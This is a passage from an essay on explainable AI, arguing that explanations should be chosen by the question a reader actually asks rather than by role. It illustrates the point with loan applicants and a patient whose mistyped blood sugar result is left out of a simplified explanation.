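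XstrAI and COMPASS both decide how to present information that someone has already chosen. The chatbot that Xuan and colleagues tested comes closer to the six steps, because it chooses an explanation to fit the user's question. It is also the only one of the three with evidence from a sizeable test of people's understanding.

### Why a reader's role is not enough

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting people by role confuses what they know with what they need. People usually assume that model builders want detail about single cases and features because they are experts, but an auditor with less technical knowledge may want the same detail. Dhar and colleagues' scheme has this problem because they recommend circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders only for developers, although they say elsewhere that auditors may need to know about a model's internal workings. An auditor who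 wants to know why a language model breaks rules is one example.

People in the same role also ask different questions. Three applicants with Ben's income and savings could have three different concerns:

- One wants to reapply, and needs a counterfactual.
- One believes that the bank has recorded her savings wrongly, and needs to see the data it used.
- One suspects that the bank refuses people from his neighbourhood more often, and needs figures for many applicants, which no explanation of his own case can provide.

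A system that classified all three only as customers would give them the same letter. Roles also change over time. Dhar and colleagues note that a developer may act as a validator during an audit, and Hong and colleagues found that practitioners' tasks changed between planning, building and deploying a model.

Simplifying an explanation for a particular role can remove information the reader needs. Suppose a clinic has typed a patient's blood sugar as 180 instead of 108, and a model predicts diabetes as a result. If the patient is told only that blood sugar raised the score, the explanation is true of the model and easy to read, but the patient has no way to spot the mistake. XstrAI includes the value in its texts for clinicians but leaves it out of those for patients, even though the patient may be the one who remembers the correct result.

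A reader's role is still a reasonable basis for choosing vocabulary and guessing their first question, and it can indicate what access they have. The content should depend on the question they actually ask, and a short explanation should give them a way to find the values, directions and counter-evidence it leaves out.
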